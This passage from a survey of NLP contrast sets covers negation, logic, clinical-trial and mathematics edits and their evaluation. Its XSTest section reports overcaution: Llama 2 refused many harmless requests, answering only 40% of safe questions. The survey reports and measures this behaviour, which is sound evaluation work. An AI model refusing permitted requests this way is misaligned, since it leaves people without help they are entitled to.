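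It is also unclear what the set contains. Petrov says it consists of edits that change the label. But BERT-base, a larger model, scored only 5 to 32% on LIT's label-changing edits of SNLI and about 90% on those that kept the label. A score of 74.9% would make more sense if most of Petrov's edits kept the label. His main example changes "trail" to "forest trail", which none of LIT's rules can do. In that example, "hiking on a forest trail" is labeled a contradiction of "hiking up a rocky mountain trail", although a mountain trail can run through a forest.

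Petrov examined 20 of the model's errors by hand and most often attributed them to word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. He was looking for causes of error, and a sample of the model's errors can't show how many of the set's labels are wrong. When he trained the model on a fifth of the edits, it scored 90.7% on the rest, but it may just have learned LIT's rules, as RoBERTa seems to have done.

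Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, generated contrast sets with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of a grammar. For 500 SNLI test examples of each label, Gemini rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. This produced 3,000 edits in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the SNLI test set and 83.2% on the edits.

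Lin reviewed a random 10% of the edits and judged them accurate, but he doesn't say how many errors he found or whether anyone else checked the edits. By the same formula, wrong labels on 7% of the edits would explain the whole 5.8-point drop. About 21 of the 300 edits he reviewed would then have wrong labels, enough that a careful reader should notice. His check is therefore better than none, but much weaker than a blind review by several people with a published error rate.

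The instructions to Gemini may also have made the edits easy, since they required each contradiction to "be obvious and leave no room for ambiguity". Gill and colleagues found that generated question-answering edits also tended to be easier.

Lin also added the 3,000 edits to the training data, after which the model scored 90.6% on them. That score is weak evidence of improvement, because the model had already seen those examples and their labels. On a second set of Gemini's edits, which is a better test, the score rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. The extra training corrected 4.7% of the predictions and made 1.7% wrong, a difference too large to be due to chance in a set of about 3,000. But Gemini wrote both sets, so part of the gain could come from learning patterns particular to its edits.

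### Negations that matter and negations that don't

NLI researchers have also built contrast sets that test a single phenomenon. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) has 1,202 sets of six examples each, which test whether models understand which part of a sentence a negation affects. It builds on MoNLI, an earlier dataset created by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one.

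"The cowboy fell off a horse" does not entail "The cowboy fell off a racehorse", since the horse could have been another kind. Negating the verb in both sentences makes the entailment valid, because someone who did not fall off any horse did not fall off a racehorse. But a negation elsewhere in the sentence, such as "the cowboy, who was not very old", does not affect the entailment, and two negations of the same event cancel out.

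The table compares three models with a hypothetical one that ignores negation. The DeBERTa models differ only in whether their training included MoNLI, and the InstructGPT scores are for the best prompt tested.

| Negations in each sentence | DeBERTa, general NLI training | DeBERTa, with MoNLI | InstructGPT | Ignoring negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 | 100 |
| One with no effect | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 | 100 |
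| Two with no effect | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 | 100 |
| Two that cancel out | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 | 100 |
| One that matters | 5.0 | 100 | 69 | 0 |
| One that matters and one that doesn't | 5.0 | 100 | 43 | 0 |

With general training, DeBERTa behaved much as if the negations were not there. Training on MoNLI fixed this, but MoNLI has no examples with two negations that cancel out, and the model's score on such examples fell to 8.9%. It had learned that a negation reverses the answer, but not that a second one can reverse it back. Testing the model on an ordinary pair with and without "not" would not have revealed this mistake.

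InstructGPT averaged 82%, but a model that ignores negation would score 67%. Contrast consistency would be a better guide, since a model that ignores negation gets at least two examples wrong in every set and would score zero. The wording of the task also mattered. When She and colleagues tested the same kind of reasoning by asking InstructGPT to finish short stories, 92 to 95% of its endings made sense.

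DeBERTa got every ScoNe test example right once the researchers added ScoNe's training examples to its training data. In 2026 Tan and Blanco found that models trained this way still scored above 99% on several parts of the test, which was too high to compare the models, so they trained on SNLI and used ScoNe only for testing. Perfect scores after training on the same six patterns show that a model can learn those patterns, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles negation in general.

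### Statements about clinical trials

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition on medical NLI. Systems had to decide whether reports of breast cancer trials entailed or contradicted a statement. The organisers made 5,000 edited versions of 500 test statements. Experts had written the original statements, but ChatGPT 3.5 wrote most of the edits, and people corrected or removed the bad ones.

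Some edits changed the meaning, such as replacing "14 days" with "3 hours". Others preserved it by paraphrasing the statement, writing "2 weeks" for "14 days" or adding a medical definition. Many were complete rewordings, so this set is less minimal than the ones experts wrote in 2020.

The organisers did not publish accuracy for the edited statements. They calculated how often a system changed a correct answer when the edit reversed the label, and how often it kept its answer when the meaning stayed the same. Two systems scored 0.70 on the original statements by a measure similar to accuracy, but one changed 87% of the answers it should have and the other only 28%.

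GPT-4 changed its answer for 95% of the edits that required a change, more than any other system in the published ranking that scored as high on the original statements. But it kept its answer for only 78% of the edits that preserved the meaning. This lower score raises the possibility that GPT-4 tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the wording was unfamiliar. That would help it on the meaning-changing edits, most of which create contradictions, and hurt it on the meaning-preserving ones. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

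### Control edits in DeltaLogic

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, made such controls part of a test of logical reasoning. A model reads some premises and says whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. One premise then changes, and the model answers the same question again. There are four kinds of edit:

- adding a premise that supports the conclusion;
- adding a fact that defeats it;
- removing a premise that it depends on;
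- adding an irrelevant fact, which should leave the answer unchanged.

Suppose the premises are that every bird in a park can fly and that Polly is a bird in the park. It follows that Polly can fly. Removing the second premise makes the conclusion uncertain, but adding a premise that the park opens at nine doesn't affect it.

When every edit in a test reverses the answer, as in the COMPL-AI framework's BoolQ test, a model can succeed by switching its answer whenever it detects an edit. This strategy fails on control edits, which change the text but not the answer. Controls can therefore distinguish a model that responds to the meaning of an edit from one that only detects it.

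The table shows Dhanda's main results as percentages. "Inertia" is how often a model kept its old answer when the correct one changed, and "over-flip" is how often it changed its answer after an irrelevant edit.

| Model | Tests | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Inertia | Over-flip | "Uncertain" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
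| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 20 | 10 | 35 |

None of the Qwen models changed an answer after an irrelevant edit, but this means little for the two larger ones, which also kept most of the answers they should have changed. The smallest answered "uncertain" every time, which is correct whenever a necessary premise is removed. It therefore scored ten points higher after the edits, and a single accuracy score would not have shown why.

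Phi-4-mini did best, and it was the only model to over-flip. Its rates are consistent with a test of ten changed answers and ten controls, in which it kept two outdated answers and wrongly changed one control. One such error is not enough to show that it tends to over-flip. Qwen3-1.7B's 20-point drop is also uncertain, since it went from 20 correct answers before the edits to 14 after. Dhanda built 100 tests but ran only these subsets because he had no graphics cards. The models are also very small by current standards, so the scores don't show how leading models would perform.

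Qwen3-1.7B handled every added support correctly but failed on every removed support and every defeating fact. The format could be partly responsible, because the model's first answer stays in the conversation and the model may copy it when answering again. Asking about the edited premises in a new conversation would test this.

The labels for defeating facts also need more explanation. In classical logic, a new premise cannot cancel a conclusion that already follows. Adding a fact that denies such a conclusion makes the premises contradictory, and the right answer then depends on a convention about which premise to trust. Dhanda derives the labels from the source datasets and the intended effect of each edit, and reports no human check of them. This method is adequate for edits that remove the only support for a conclusion, but less convincing for edits that add a defeating fact.

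### Mathematics problems

People still write contrast sets for tasks where a wrong answer has serious consequences or is hard to detect. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. The students wrote two versions of each problem, changing the answer but as little of the text as possible. The original method of solution still works on the "simple" version but fails on the "hard" one.

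In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three chosen at random give presentations. The chance that the three sit in a row is 1/12. The hard edit puts the presentations in order and requires the second presenter to sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of those it treated the new condition as the old one.

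All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple edits and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

The hard edits are designed to make the problems harder, so shortcuts may not explain most of the drop. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by o1-mini and 20 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight of o1-mini's and five of Claude's to memorised methods or answers. The simple edits give clearer evidence of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5% of those from its test set. After the simple edits, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems, so nearly all its advantage on the training problems came from memorisation.

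The answers were checked more rigorously than those in any of the rule-made sets. Each student rechecked their own work, another student independently solved or verified the problem, and the team reviewed every case where o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer. The last step would miss a wrong answer only if o1-mini gave the same one.

### Safe and unsafe requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in *XSTest*, which tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. They used GPT-4 and online dictionaries to help write 250 safe questions containing words that often appear in dangerous ones, then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe questions. For example, a chatbot should help someone "kill a Python process" but refuse to help them "kill a person".

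Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions but fully answered only 40% of the safe ones. Mistral-7B, without safety instructions, answered 98% of the safe questions but fully refused only 24% of the unsafe ones. Each model would look nearly perfect on one half of the test. GPT-4 did well on both halves, answering 92% of the safe questions and refusing 98% of the unsafe ones.

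Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models react too strongly to particular words, such as "kill", much as an NLI model might react to "not". Two of the researchers judged each response and agreed at least 94% of the time for every model. This is good evidence that the scores are accurate, though not that every reader would agree on what is safe.

In *A Novel Challenge Set for Hebrew Morphological Disambiguation and Diacritics Restoration*, Shmidman, Guedalia and colleagues (2020) use the term "contrast set" for more than 56,000 sentences containing Hebrew words with two possible readings. They collected these sentences from existing texts instead of editing examples, so two sentences with different readings of the same word may differ in every other word.

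### Sets by author of the edits

The scores below come from different models and measures, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable. The XSTest scores are the share of safe questions answered and unsafe questions refused.

| Author of the edits | Contrast set | Size | Example of scores, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | ScoNe, by She and colleagues | 1,202 sets of six | DeBERTa: 82.0 without negation → 5.0 with one that matters |
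| Experts | MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues | 279 simple and 279 hard edits | o1-mini: 94.3 → 78.5 on hard edits |
| Experts | XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues | 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions | GPT-4: 91.6 → 97.5 |
| Rules | LIT edits of MNLI, by Li and colleagues | About 1,000 test pairs with "may" | RoBERTa-large: 90.9 → 15.1 |
| Rules | LIT edits of SNLI, by Petrov | 14,363 edits | ELECTRA-small: 89.8 → 74.9 |
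| Rules | DeltaLogic, by Dhanda | 100 tests, of which 20 or 30 per model were scored | Phi-4-mini: 95.0 → 85.0 |
| Language model | Gemini edits of SNLI, by Lin | 3,000 edits | ELECTRA-small: 89.0 → 83.2 |
| Language model, with human correction | Clinical-trial statements, by Jullien and colleagues | 5,000 edits | No edited accuracy; GPT-4 made 95% of the necessary changes |
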